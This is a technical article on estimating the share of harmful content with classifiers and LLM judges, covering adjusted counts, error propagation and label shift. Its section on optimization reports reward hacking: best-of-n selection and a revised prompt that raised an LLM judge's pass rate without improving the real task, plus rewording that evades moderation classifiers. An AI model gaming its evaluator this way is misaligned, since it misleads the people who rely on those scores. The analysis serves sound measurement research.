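# Estimating the prevalence of harmful content with AI classifiers when the content can be optimized

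## What is being counted, and who can shape it?

Prevalence estimation means finding what share of a large collection of items has some property without examining every item. Epidemiologists do it for diseases, social media companies for posts that break their rules, and AI developers for harmful responses from their models. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) estimated that the general public would find about 13% of YouTube comments on news stories toxic, compared with about 9% on Twitter and 8% on Reddit.

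Prevalence is the true share of items that have a given property, meaning the share that careful reviewers would find if they looked at everything. Reviewers can almost never do that, so a classifier labels most of the items. A classifier is any automated labeller that marks an item positive (it has the property) or negative. Many classifiers are now language models that are given the text of a policy and a post and output a label. A language model that labels the outputs of other models in this way is called an LLM judge. Every classifier makes mistakes, so the reliability of a count based on its labels depends on what the analyst knows about those mistakes. That knowledge goes out of date when somebody changes the items in response to the classifier.

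### The population and the unit

A share needs a denominator. On a social platform the obvious choice is posts, but the large platforms mostly count views. Facebook gave its reasons in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019): content does harm by being seen, and a few posts take most of the views. A post with a million views is therefore a million times more likely to enter Facebook's sample than a post with one. The company likened this to air-quality monitoring, where regulators want the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. YouTube's "violative view rate", which Google's *Transparency Report* describes, also starts from a random sample of views, which reviewers then check. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, write the quantity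 as

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

where C is the number of views that item j received on a given day and Y is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not.

Prevalence can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by posts or by views. Suppose ten posts in a thousand break a rule, so prevalence by posts is 1%. If moderators catch them early and they draw 50 of the day's 100,000 views, prevalence by views is 0.05%. If one goes viral and the ten together draw 5,000 of those views, it is 5%.

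Chat systems raise the same problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages in the same traffic showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicide, the company estimated 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages. Those two figures can't be converted into each other, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

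The gap is widest in safety testing, where researchers send a model harmful requests, often several times each, and report an attack success rate. That term has at least two meanings, the share of responses that are harmful and the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, which rises with every extra try. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 with 392 responses allowed per prompt and a rival scored 0.31 with one. If a prompt draws a harmful response 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Either quantity can be worth knowing, since a persistent attacker gets many tries and most users do not, but comparing one with the other reveals very little about which attack is stronger.

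Facebook (2021) described prevalence as the violating content that people see "because we missed it". The company's detection systems have already removed much of what they could recognize before anyone draws a sample of views, so the violations left in the sample are disproportionately the ones those systems handle badly.

### Why an accurate classifier can miscount

Harmful content is rare by most of these measures. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07 to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20 to 0.21%. At 0.08%, a random sample of 10,000 views contains about eight violations on average, but chance alone could make it three or fourteen. A team wanting a steady daily figure from plain random sampling would have to review far more than 10,000 items a day, nearly all of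 them harmless.

Automated labels are therefore appealing. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model made their measurements about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper, which let Pinterest measure daily. In March 2026 Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools would help measure prevalence from its next reports onward. Researchers who test language models have also turned to automated labels because human evaluation at the scale of current testing has become prohibitively expensive, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes.

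People still supply the labels against which analysts check the classifier. These gold labels, which analysts treat as the truth, usually come from trained reviewers. At Pinterest, policy specialists label a gold set, and the classifier has to reach a minimum quality on it before a metric goes live. After that, human reviewers check a random sample of each day's items. Gold labels can still be wrong. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. On Instagram, measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organized their work.

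An analyst who has gold labels can sort the classifier's decisions into four cells. The numbers below adapt an example about rooftop solar panels from *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023). Of 1,000 posts, 100 break a rule, and the classifier correctly labels 98% of the violating posts and 97% of the others.

| | Classifier marks positive | Classifier marks negative | Total |
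|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label positive | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Gold label negative | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive items that the classifier marks positive, here 98 of 100. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative items that it marks positive, here 27 of 900, or 3%. Precision is the share of items marked positive that are truly positive, here 98 of 125, or 78%. The raw count is the share of all items that the classifier marks positive, with no correction. Here it is 125 of 1,000, or 12.5%, while the prevalence is 10%.

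So a classifier that gives the right verdict on 97% of posts overstates the problem by a quarter, because the 3% error rate applies to the larger group, the harmless posts. More data will not help, since the same rates applied to ten million posts give 12.5% again. The overestimate is proportionally much larger at the prevalences Meta reports. If 100 of 100,000 views are violating, the same classifier marks 98 of them along with 2,997 harmless ones, giving an estimate of 3.1% when the true prevalence is 0.1%. OpenAI makes this point about its own figures using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

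A classifier's errors can also cancel out. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes an imperfect classifier that counts exactly 1,000 positives where there are 1,000, because its false positives happen to equal the positives it missed. For the classifier in the table, this happens only when 60% of posts break the rule. The raw count is too high at any lower prevalence and too low at any higher one.

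A judge's overall accuracy also doesn't determine whether its count will be too high or too low. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that each give harmful responses to half of the attacks on them, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. For the first model, the judge flags 76% of harmful responses (the TPR) and 16% of harmless ones (the FPR), so it is expected to count 46% of responses as harmful. For the second, the rates are 90% and 30%, and the expected figure is 60%. The figures differ because the judge's mistakes split differently between misses and false alarms. An analyst who knows both rates can calculate the prevalence from the raw count, provided that the rates hold for the items being counted.

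Precision alone is not enough to estimate prevalence, because it leaves out violations that nobody acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of the content the company acted on that actually broke the rules. Meta's enforcement precision on Facebook averaged around 91% at the end of June 2026.

### Who can change what is measured

People who write content are the most familiar case. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) note in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that people facing a consequential decision often use what they know of the decision rule to get the outcome they want, as when job applicants polish a résumé for screening software. On social platforms, some writers reword their posts so that moderation systems miss them while readers still understand, a practice that *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) models.

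Even if a generative model has no stake in the outcome, its developer may train it against a classifier or use one to choose among its outputs. In both cases, the classifier's decisions help determine which responses there are to count.

The third party is the audited company, which can affect the result without changing any item because it controls what the auditor sees. In 2018 and 2019 an outside expert panel, the Data Transparency Advisory Group, reviewed Facebook's measurement of violations. According to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), the panel relied on the processes and information the company provided and did not have unrestricted access to its systems; Facebook cited user privacy and the complexity of its data. Google retained the statistician Arnold Barnett to review YouTube's violative view rate. According to Analysis Group's *YouTube’s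 Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), Barnett worked from company documents, interviews with Google's data scientists, and illustrative summary data. There is no sign of manipulation in either case. But a reviewer with this kind of access can judge whether a method is sensible, and is much less likely to notice if the underlying data are unrepresentative.

### Optimization without intent

This problem can arise even when nobody is trying to cheat, because choosing items by their classifier score is enough to cause it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study "best-of-n" sampling, in which a model produces n candidate responses and a scoring model picks the one it rates highest. They compare the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most. Even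 without any training, the top-scoring response is more likely than the others to be one that the scorer overrates, and the likelihood grows with n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same drift towards over-optimistic scores in models that control robots.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares changes to a model's weights, selection among its outputs, and revisions to its prompt, and argues that all three can exploit an evaluator's flaw without the optimizer understanding it. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge was more likely to pass, but the system became no more precise at its actual task of finding defects. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a similar effect in safety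 testing. Its five attack methods were not designed to exploit the judge, but those that produce many candidates and keep the ones the judge marks harmful also collect its false positives, which inflates their success rates.

The direction of the error depends on whether selection keeps content that a classifier marks as harmful, which accumulates false positives, or content that it marks as harmless, which accumulates misses. The second is more common in deployment. Suppose a model writes 10,000 drafts, 1,000 of them harmful, and the developer discards every draft marked by a classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The filter removes 900 harmful drafts and 450 harmless ones. Of the 8,650 that remain, 100 are harmful, so the filter has reduced prevalence from 10% to about 1.2%. If an auditor then runs the same classifier on the released responses, it marks none of them, because the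 developer has already discarded every draft it would mark. Its TPR on this population is zero, even though nobody tried to evade it.

Pinterest's system avoids the crudest version of this problem. Dobi and colleagues use the enforcement models' scores only to decide which items to sample more heavily, and they reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A separate model labels the items. This gives less protection if the two kinds of model miss the same content.

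Khalaf and colleagues show that under some conditions true quality keeps improving as selection by score gets stronger. Wahi points out that a scorer that is wrong by the same amount on every output still ranks them correctly. The damage from selection depends on where the classifier's errors lie relative to the outputs that selection favours.

The raw count can therefore fall for two reasons. Miller and colleagues call a response to a classifier "improvement" if it changes the true label for the better, and "gaming" if it changes only the prediction. For harmful content, improvement means that the content is no longer harmful, and gaming means that it is still harmful but the classifier labels it harmless. In the table's example, 100 of the 1,000 posts are violating and the classifier marks 125. If the people who posted 50 of the violating posts replace them with harmless ones, the classifier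 should mark about 78. If they instead reword those posts so that the classifier misses all 50, it marks 76. The raw count falls by almost the same amount, but 50 violating posts remain in the first case and 100 in the second.

In the second case the classifier's TPR has dropped from 98% to 49%, but the raw count doesn't show the drop. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that rewards improvement is in general as hard as working out cause and effect, because the designer has to know whether, say, contributing to open-source projects makes someone a better engineer. Measuring content is easier in this respect, because a reviewer who receives the reworded post can read it and label it again.

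## How do adjusted counts correct a classifier's errors?

If p is the prevalence, the harmful items that a classifier catches make up p × TPR of the collection on average, and its false alarms make up (1 − p) × FPR. The expected raw count, q, is the sum of the two:

$$q = p\cdot\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$$

Collecting the terms in p gives q = FPR + p(TPR − FPR), and solving for p gives the adjusted count:

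$$p = \frac{q - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

The subtraction removes the share of items that the classifier would mark even if nothing were harmful. The division is needed because the expected raw count ranges only from the FPR, when no items are harmful, to the TPR, when all are. Statisticians call the width of that range, TPR minus FPR, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. For the classifier in the earlier table, which marked 12.5% of posts, the adjusted count is (12.5 − 3)/(98 − 3), or 10%, which is the true prevalence.

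Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for disease screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, note that it fails when TPR equals FPR, because the expected raw count is then the same at every prevalence. In machine learning, the correction goes back to George Forman's papers of 2005 and 2008. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* credits Forman with first treating counting as a separate machine-learning task. His aim was to learn from technical support logs what kinds of help a service desk's customers needed. Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, used the same formula to estimate what share of hotel reviews on six sites, including TripAdvisor and Yelp, were fake.

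### Small errors in the false positive rate

Suppose 1% of posts break a rule and the classifier has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02. Of 100,000 posts, it marks 900 of the 1,000 violating ones and 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so the raw count is 2.88%. The adjusted count is (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88, which recovers the 1%.

Now suppose the FPR is 0.025, but the analyst still believes it is 0.02. The classifier marks 900 violating posts and 2,475 harmless ones, a raw count of 3.375%. The formula then returns about 1.56%, so an error of half a percentage point in the FPR has raised the estimate by more than half.

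The size of this error is (1 − p)/J times the mistake in the FPR, so it hardly depends on prevalence when prevalence is low. In this example it is about 0.56 percentage points. If 30% of posts broke the rule, the analyst would report 30.4%, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 0.1% of posts broke it, the analyst would report 0.67%, nearly seven times the true rate.

Mistakes in the TPR matter much less for rare harms, because they affect only the few items that are harmful. If the TPR is really 0.85 and the analyst assumes 0.90, the estimate is 0.94% instead of 1%. A small mistake in the FPR changes the estimate about (1 − p)/p times as much as a mistake of the same size in the TPR, or 99 times as much at a prevalence of 1%.

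Many harms on large platforms are rarer still. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook policies whose violations have a prevalence between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. To estimate a prevalence of one in 10,000 to within a tenth of its value, an analyst would need to know the FPR to within about a thousandth of a percentage point. Torabi and colleagues group items by classifier score instead of correcting a raw count this way. They then estimate the share of violations in each group from recent human labels and report an upper bound on prevalence.

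### Estimates below zero

The formula can return impossible values. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) lists the conditions for a valid result. The estimated TPR must exceed the estimated FPR, and the raw count must lie between them. A raw count below the FPR gives a negative prevalence, and one above the TPR gives a prevalence over 100%.

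A negative estimate sometimes means that the assumed rates are wrong. If the FPR in the example were really 0.01, the raw count would be 1.89% and the adjusted count −0.125%, however many posts the classifier labelled. But a negative estimate can also arise by chance when the rates are exactly right. If the prevalence is 0.1%, the original classifier marks about 21 posts on average in a sample of 1,000. Any sample in which it marks fewer than 20 gives a negative estimate, which happens in nearly four samples out of ten.

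The usual remedy is to clip the estimate, replacing negative values with zero. Clipping makes each estimate more plausible but biases the average upwards, because it raises the lowest estimates and leaves the rest unchanged. In the case just described, the clipped estimates average about 0.26%, more than twice the true prevalence. A platform that publishes a quarterly average of daily estimates should therefore average the unclipped estimates and clip only the result, if it clips at all.

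Bayesian methods also avoid impossible values, because they restrict the prevalence, the TPR and the FPR to between 0 and 1. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for each and updates all three together on the data. Ott and colleagues did this for hotel reviews, partly because the plain formula treats the estimated error rates as exact. If the analyst starts by treating every prevalence as equally likely, the approach still tends to overestimate the prevalence of very rare harms, because the estimate is an average of plausible values that are all above zero.

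### Why the correction adds noise

If the analyst knows the error rates exactly and the classifier labels n randomly chosen items, the variance of the adjusted count is

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{n\,J^2}$$

The numerator and n give the chance variation in the raw count. The raw count moves by only J points for every point of prevalence, so each point of noise in the raw count becomes 1/J points of noise in the estimate. The correction therefore multiplies the variance by 1/J², which is 1.3 when J is 0.88, 4 when J is 0.5, and 25 when J is 0.2.

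An analyst can reduce the error in an adjusted count by choosing the threshold, which is the score above which the classifier marks an item. Forman's Median Sweep method computes an adjusted count at many thresholds, discards the counts from thresholds where J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is one quarter or less, and takes the median of the rest.

The noise that the correction adds can outweigh the bias it removes. The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3, and 45% of a model's responses are harmful. The judge's false positives and false negatives nearly cancel at this prevalence, so the raw count averages 48%, only three points too high. With 200 responses, the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is 4.6 points for the raw count and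 8.8 points for the adjusted count, even though the adjusted count is right on average. More data shrinks the variance but not the bias, so the adjusted count has the smaller typical error once there are more than about 1,460 responses.

For rare harms, the raw count is usually so biased that the adjusted count is much more accurate if the analyst knows the classifier's error rates. But the analyst usually has to estimate them. In the example with a prevalence of 1%, the raw count is 1.9 percentage points too high. If the analyst estimated the FPR from only 50 harmless items, uncertainty in that estimate alone gives the adjusted count a standard error of about 2.2 points, even with unlimited machine labels.

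### Carrying both sources of uncertainty

The calibration set is the collection of items with both a gold label and a classifier label, from which the analyst estimates the TPR and FPR. If it contains m₁ positive and m₀ negative items, the variance of the adjusted count is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}\right]$$

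The n items labeled only by the classifier contribute just the leading term. Running the classifier on a million more posts shrinks that term to almost nothing but does not change the other two, so an interval based on the leading term alone can be very narrow and still badly wrong.

Edwards and colleagues give an example from HIV testing. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected women. Adjusting the count for these errors gives an estimated prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the researchers had known the error rates exactly, the standard error would have been about 1.6 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the validation study. The estimate would have been 5.7% if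 the test had flagged none of those women, and about −1% if it had flagged two.

Including the extra terms does not guarantee a good interval. Flor and colleagues simulated a million data sets under 1,000 combinations of prevalence, error rates and sample sizes, and checked how often each method's 95% interval contained the true prevalence. The traditional intervals missed the true prevalence far too often, including Rogan and Gladen's own, which accounts for the uncertainty in the error rates but relies on a normal approximation that works poorly. A Bayesian interval and Lang and Reiczigel's 2014 interval performed as they should. However, Flor and colleagues drew the true prevalence evenly from 0 to 100%, so their results provide little evidence about how the intervals perform for harms that affect one item in a thousand.

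In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the Lang-Reiczigel interval to LLM judges. The method adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count before applying the variance formula, so that a small calibration set with no observed errors doesn't imply an error rate of exactly zero. They tested it on a simulated judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. Across the range of true values, the 95% interval contained the truth about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw count almost never did, except near the one value where the judge's errors cancel.

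### Dividing the gold labels between the classes

The variance formula also shows where gold labels do most good. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing them between the classes:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{1-\mathrm{TPR}}}$$

The procedure first labels a small pilot set, for example ten items of each class, to get rough error rates, and then uses the rule to divide the remaining labels between the two classes. In the example with 1% prevalence, the rule assigns about 15 harmless items to each harmful one. With 1,000 gold labels and unlimited machine labels, the interval is about 27% shorter than with an equal split.

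The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, so it uses the raw count in place of the prevalence. For rare harms, the raw count can be several times too high. The best division here would be about 46 to one, but it would shorten the interval by only one more percentage point.

Choosing items by class is difficult in practice because nobody knows an item's true class before labelling it. A platform could take its harmful examples from posts that moderators have already removed, but if the classifier helped find those posts, it will look better at catching violations than it is.

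### When is the correction worth it?

An analyst could instead gold-label a random sample of items and report the share that are harmful, without using a classifier. Lee and colleagues compare the variance of this estimate with that of the adjusted count, assuming the same number of gold labels and unlimited machine labels. The adjusted count has the lower variance when the classifier is accurate and the prevalence is near 50%. If the classifier is equally accurate on both classes, the adjusted count has the higher variance at every prevalence when accuracy is below 85%, and at a prevalence of 1% it needs an accuracy of about 99% to have the lower variance. With a TPR of 0.90 and a prevalence of 1%, the FPR must be below about 0.7%, so as a rough rule the FPR must be smaller than the prevalence.

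Lee and colleagues also compared seven LLM judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous models' responses. None was accurate enough for the adjusted count to beat human labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes estimators that combine the gold labels with the classifier's labels more efficiently than the adjusted count does when the calibration set is a random sample of the items being counted. The adjusted count uses the gold labels only to estimate the TPR and FPR, but in a random sample those labels also provide a direct estimate of how common the harm is.

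The efficient estimator uses the gold labels to find the share of truly harmful items among those the judge marked positive, which is the judge's precision, and among those it marked negative. It then averages the two shares, weighted by how many items in the full collection the judge marked positive and negative. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples no other standard estimator has a lower variance under these conditions. Prediction-powered inference adds the average gap between gold and machine labels to the raw count. When suitably tuned, it has the same variance as the efficient estimator. Otherwise, its variance falls between those of the efficient estimator and the adjusted count.

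The table applies their formulas to the running example, with a prevalence of 1%, a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 0.02, 10,000 random gold labels and unlimited machine labels.

| Estimator | What it takes from the gold labels | 95% interval, in percentage points | Still correct if only the prevalence has changed since calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted count | TPR and FPR | ± 0.32 | Yes |
| Gold labels alone | Share of harmful items | ± 0.20 | No |
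| Efficient estimator | Share of harmful items within each verdict | ± 0.17 | No |

The gap grows quickly as the judge gets worse. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with a judge that was right 60% of the time on each class, the adjusted count's intervals were about ten times as wide as the efficient estimator's. They also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with two LLM judges, three pairs of models and 41 to 49 gold labels per pair. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The adjusted count's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they barely narrowed down a quantity that must lie between 0 and 100%. The best methods gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide.

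The last column of the table shows why analysts should use the adjusted count anyway. Suppose the analyst calibrates when the prevalence is 1%, and it then doubles while the error rates stay the same. The raw count rises from 2.88% to 3.76%, and the adjusted count correctly gives 2%. The efficient estimator gives about 1.27%, because it still uses the old precision of 31% and precision changes with prevalence. Lee and colleagues simulated calibration and test sets with different shares of positive items, and only the adjusted count stayed unbiased among the estimators they compared.

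The adjusted count wastes information when the gold labels come from a fresh random sample of the collection being counted. It is useful when the labels are older or come from a set in which someone chose the mix of classes, but in those cases the analyst has the least assurance that the error rates still hold.

### A benchmark that reports adjusted counts

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) uses the method to audit 17 language models for authoritarian attitudes. In one part of the benchmark, models write free-form reflections on statements from psychological questionnaires. Three LLM judges rate the answers, and an answer counts as authoritarian only if all three agree. This panel had a TPR of 0.38 and an FPR of 0.03 when checked against 200 hand-labelled answers.

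The panel misses most authoritarian answers, but when such answers are rare, its low FPR matters more than the higher J of a single judge. One of its members alone had a higher TPR, 0.61, but its FPR was 0.12. The calibration term for false positives in the variance formula depends on FPR(1 − FPR)/J², which is 0.24 for the panel and 0.44 for that judge.

The advantage shrinks when such answers are common, because uncertainty about the TPR then matters more. With the panel's rates, a raw count of 20% becomes 49%, and one of 31% becomes 80%. The benchmark's estimate is 79% for the Russian model GigaChat (95% interval 52% to 100%) and 17% for DeepSeek V3.2 (7% to 36%). Einwiller and colleagues resampled both the models' answers and the hand-labelled set to get these intervals, so the widths include uncertainty about the judges that the raw counts alone would have hidden.

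Another part of the benchmark uses realistic writing tasks, where authoritarian responses are much rarer and estimates for several models are below 2%. The researchers trained a new judge on 80% of 296 hand-labelled responses. Because authoritarian responses are rare, they had oversampled responses that an earlier judge had flagged, which made up 216 of the 296. The harmless responses in the set are therefore unusually easy to mistake for authoritarian ones. Before any correction for this selection, the new judge's FPR averaged 0.18 across five training runs. The final judge's FPR was 0.00 after the researchers reweighted the labelled responses to match the real mix.

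That zero is based on only about 40 harmless responses, out of about 59 responses in the held-out fifth of the data. A classifier with an FPR of several percent could make no errors on 40 items, and an FPR that high would be enough to account for most of the low estimates. Resampling may not reveal the problem, because if the held-out set contains no false positives, no resample of it will contain any. Torabi and colleagues describe the same weakness when a platform's labelled sample contains no violations.

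### Do the error rates carry over?

These calculations all assume that the TPR and FPR in the calibration set also hold for the items being counted. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both sets. That consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because an error rate is an average over many kinds of items and depends on their mix. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a response's length or style could affect the judge differently in the two sets, and they suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long responses.

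The mix can shift without anyone trying to change it. For example, if one harmless post in twenty is a news report about violence, and a classifier for violent content wrongly flags 30% of these reports but only 0.5% of other harmless posts, its overall FPR is about 2%. If a war breaks out and news reports rise to one harmless post in fifteen, the FPR rises to about 2.5%, even though the classifier's error rate on each kind of post is the same as before. An analyst who still uses the old FPR will estimate that prevalence has risen from 1% to about 1.5% when it has not changed.

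Edwards and colleagues suggest that the biggest obstacle to using the correction may be a lack of suitable information about error rates. Ott and colleagues had this problem with hotel reviews. Nobody knew which reviews on the six sites were fake, so they estimated their classifier's TPR from fakes that they had paid crowdworkers to write. The classifier caught 90% of such reviews in its original test, but it may catch more or fewer of the ones that hotels commission. Because they could not check the resulting prevalences, they concentrated on the differences between sites. Differences are safer in one respect. Dividing the difference between two raw counts by J gives the difference between the adjusted counts, so a mistake in the FPR affects the result only through J. This holds only if the classifier has the same error rates on both sites.

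## What does estimation under label shift assume?

The adjusted count stays correct when prevalence changes, as long as the TPR and FPR stay the same. They are guaranteed to do so under a condition that machine-learning researchers call label shift, or prior probability shift. Several methods rely on this condition, and some use more of the information in a classifier's scores than a raw count does.

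Let X stand for an item's content and Y for its true label. Let P be the population that the calibration set came from and Q the population the analyst wants to count. Under label shift, the class mix changes but the content within each class keeps the same distribution:

$$Q(Y)\neq P(Y),\qquad Q(X\mid Y)=P(X\mid Y)$$

Suppose scams rise from 1% to 3% of posts before a shopping holiday. This is label shift if the mix of content among scams and the mix among harmless posts both stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that a classifier then marks the same share of each class as before, because its output depends only on content. Its precision still changes with prevalence.

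Under covariate shift, the content changes but the relation between content and label does not:

$$Q(X)\neq P(X),\qquad Q(Y\mid X)=P(Y\mid X)$$

The earlier example of a war that brings more news reports to a platform fits this description. A given report is as likely to break the rule as before, but there are more of them, so the classifier's FPR rises.

The two assumptions can give different estimates from the same data. In the earlier example, the raw count rose from 2.88% to 3.76%. The adjusted count, which holds the error rates fixed, then gave 2%, while the efficient estimator, which holds the share of violations within each verdict fixed, gave 1.27%. The raw count alone can't show which assumption is right.

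Wu and Resnick suggest asking whether the label causes the content or the content causes the label. A disease causes its symptoms, so label shift is a natural assumption when an outbreak makes the disease more common. Readers find a comment toxic because of its words, which points towards covariate shift. Moderation involves both directions. A scammer decides to run a scam before writing the post, but a reviewer decides whether a joke is harassment by reading it. Lipton and colleagues note that neither assumption holds if something unobserved affects both the content and the label.

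Covariate shift is also of limited use to an analyst who works with classifier scores, because it can hold for posts without holding for their scores. If reviewers can always determine the label from the post alone, P(Y | X) stays fixed until the rule changes, even if the mix of posts changes. But posts with the same score can be very different. Suppose half of the posts that score 0.7 are violating insults and half are harmless film quotations, and a month later most are film quotations. No post's label has changed, but the share of violations at a score of 0.7 has fallen. Wu and Resnick therefore treat a stable calibration curve, meaning a stable share of positives at each score, as a separate assumption.

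### Solving for the class mix

Lipton and colleagues call their method black box shift estimation, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It has three steps.

1. Run the classifier on the calibration set and record, for each true class, how often the classifier gives each label. This table is the confusion matrix.
2. Run the classifier on the new items and record the share that get each label.
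3. Find the class shares that would produce those label shares, by solving the linear equations

$$Q(\hat Y=i)=\sum_j P(\hat Y=i\mid Y=j)\,Q(Y=j)$$

where Ŷ is the classifier's label. With two classes, the solution is the adjusted count. The method becomes more useful when a platform wants to count several kinds of violation at once. Suppose a classifier has these rates on the calibration set:

| True class | Labelled harmless | Labelled spam | Labelled hate speech |
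|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Spam | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Hate speech | 20% | 5% | 75% |

On new posts, the classifier labels 90.0% harmless, 8.06% spam and 1.94% hate speech. Only a true mix of 94% harmless, 5% spam and 1% hate speech produces these percentages, so the raw figure for hate speech is almost twice the true one. About half of the posts labelled as hate speech are harmless, and another eighth are spam.

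Besides label shift, the method has two requirements. Every class among the new items must also appear in the calibration set, because the equations have no term for a kind of violation that is missing from it. The classifier must also respond differently enough to the classes for the equations to have a single solution. With two classes, the TPR and FPR must differ. If the classifier can't tell two kinds of violation apart, the analyst can merge them into one class and still estimate the others.

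Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks as the calibration set and the new sample grow. The bound is larger when the classifier separates the classes poorly or when the class mix has changed a lot since calibration. After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had published a version of the idea in 1966, twelve years before Rogan and Gladen.

### Re-estimating prevalence from the scores

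Reducing each score to a label discards information, because posts that score 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) proposed a method that keeps the scores. The method is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between guessing hidden labels and re-estimating the quantity of interest from the guesses.

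Let π₀ be the prevalence in the calibration set and π the current estimate for the new items, which starts at π₀. Each iteration first converts every score s into the probability that the item is positive if prevalence is π:

$$s'=\frac{\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,s}{\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,s+\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi_0}\,(1-s)}$$

The average of these probabilities becomes the new π. The analyst repeats the two steps until π stops changing.

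A classifier calibrated on a set in which half the posts broke the rule might give five new posts scores of 0.90, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. In the first iteration π equals π₀, so the formula leaves the scores unchanged, and they average 34%. In the second, π is 0.34, so the formula multiplies each post's odds of being a violation by 0.34/0.66, or about 0.52. The post that scored 0.90 had odds of 9 to 1, which become about 4.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.82.

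| Original score (first iteration) | Second iteration, π = 34% | Third iteration, π = 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| **Average: 34%** | **26%** | **22%** |

The estimate converges to about 17.6%, the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the prevalence that makes these five scores most probable. Five posts are far too few for a useful estimate, but the calculation is the same for a larger sample.

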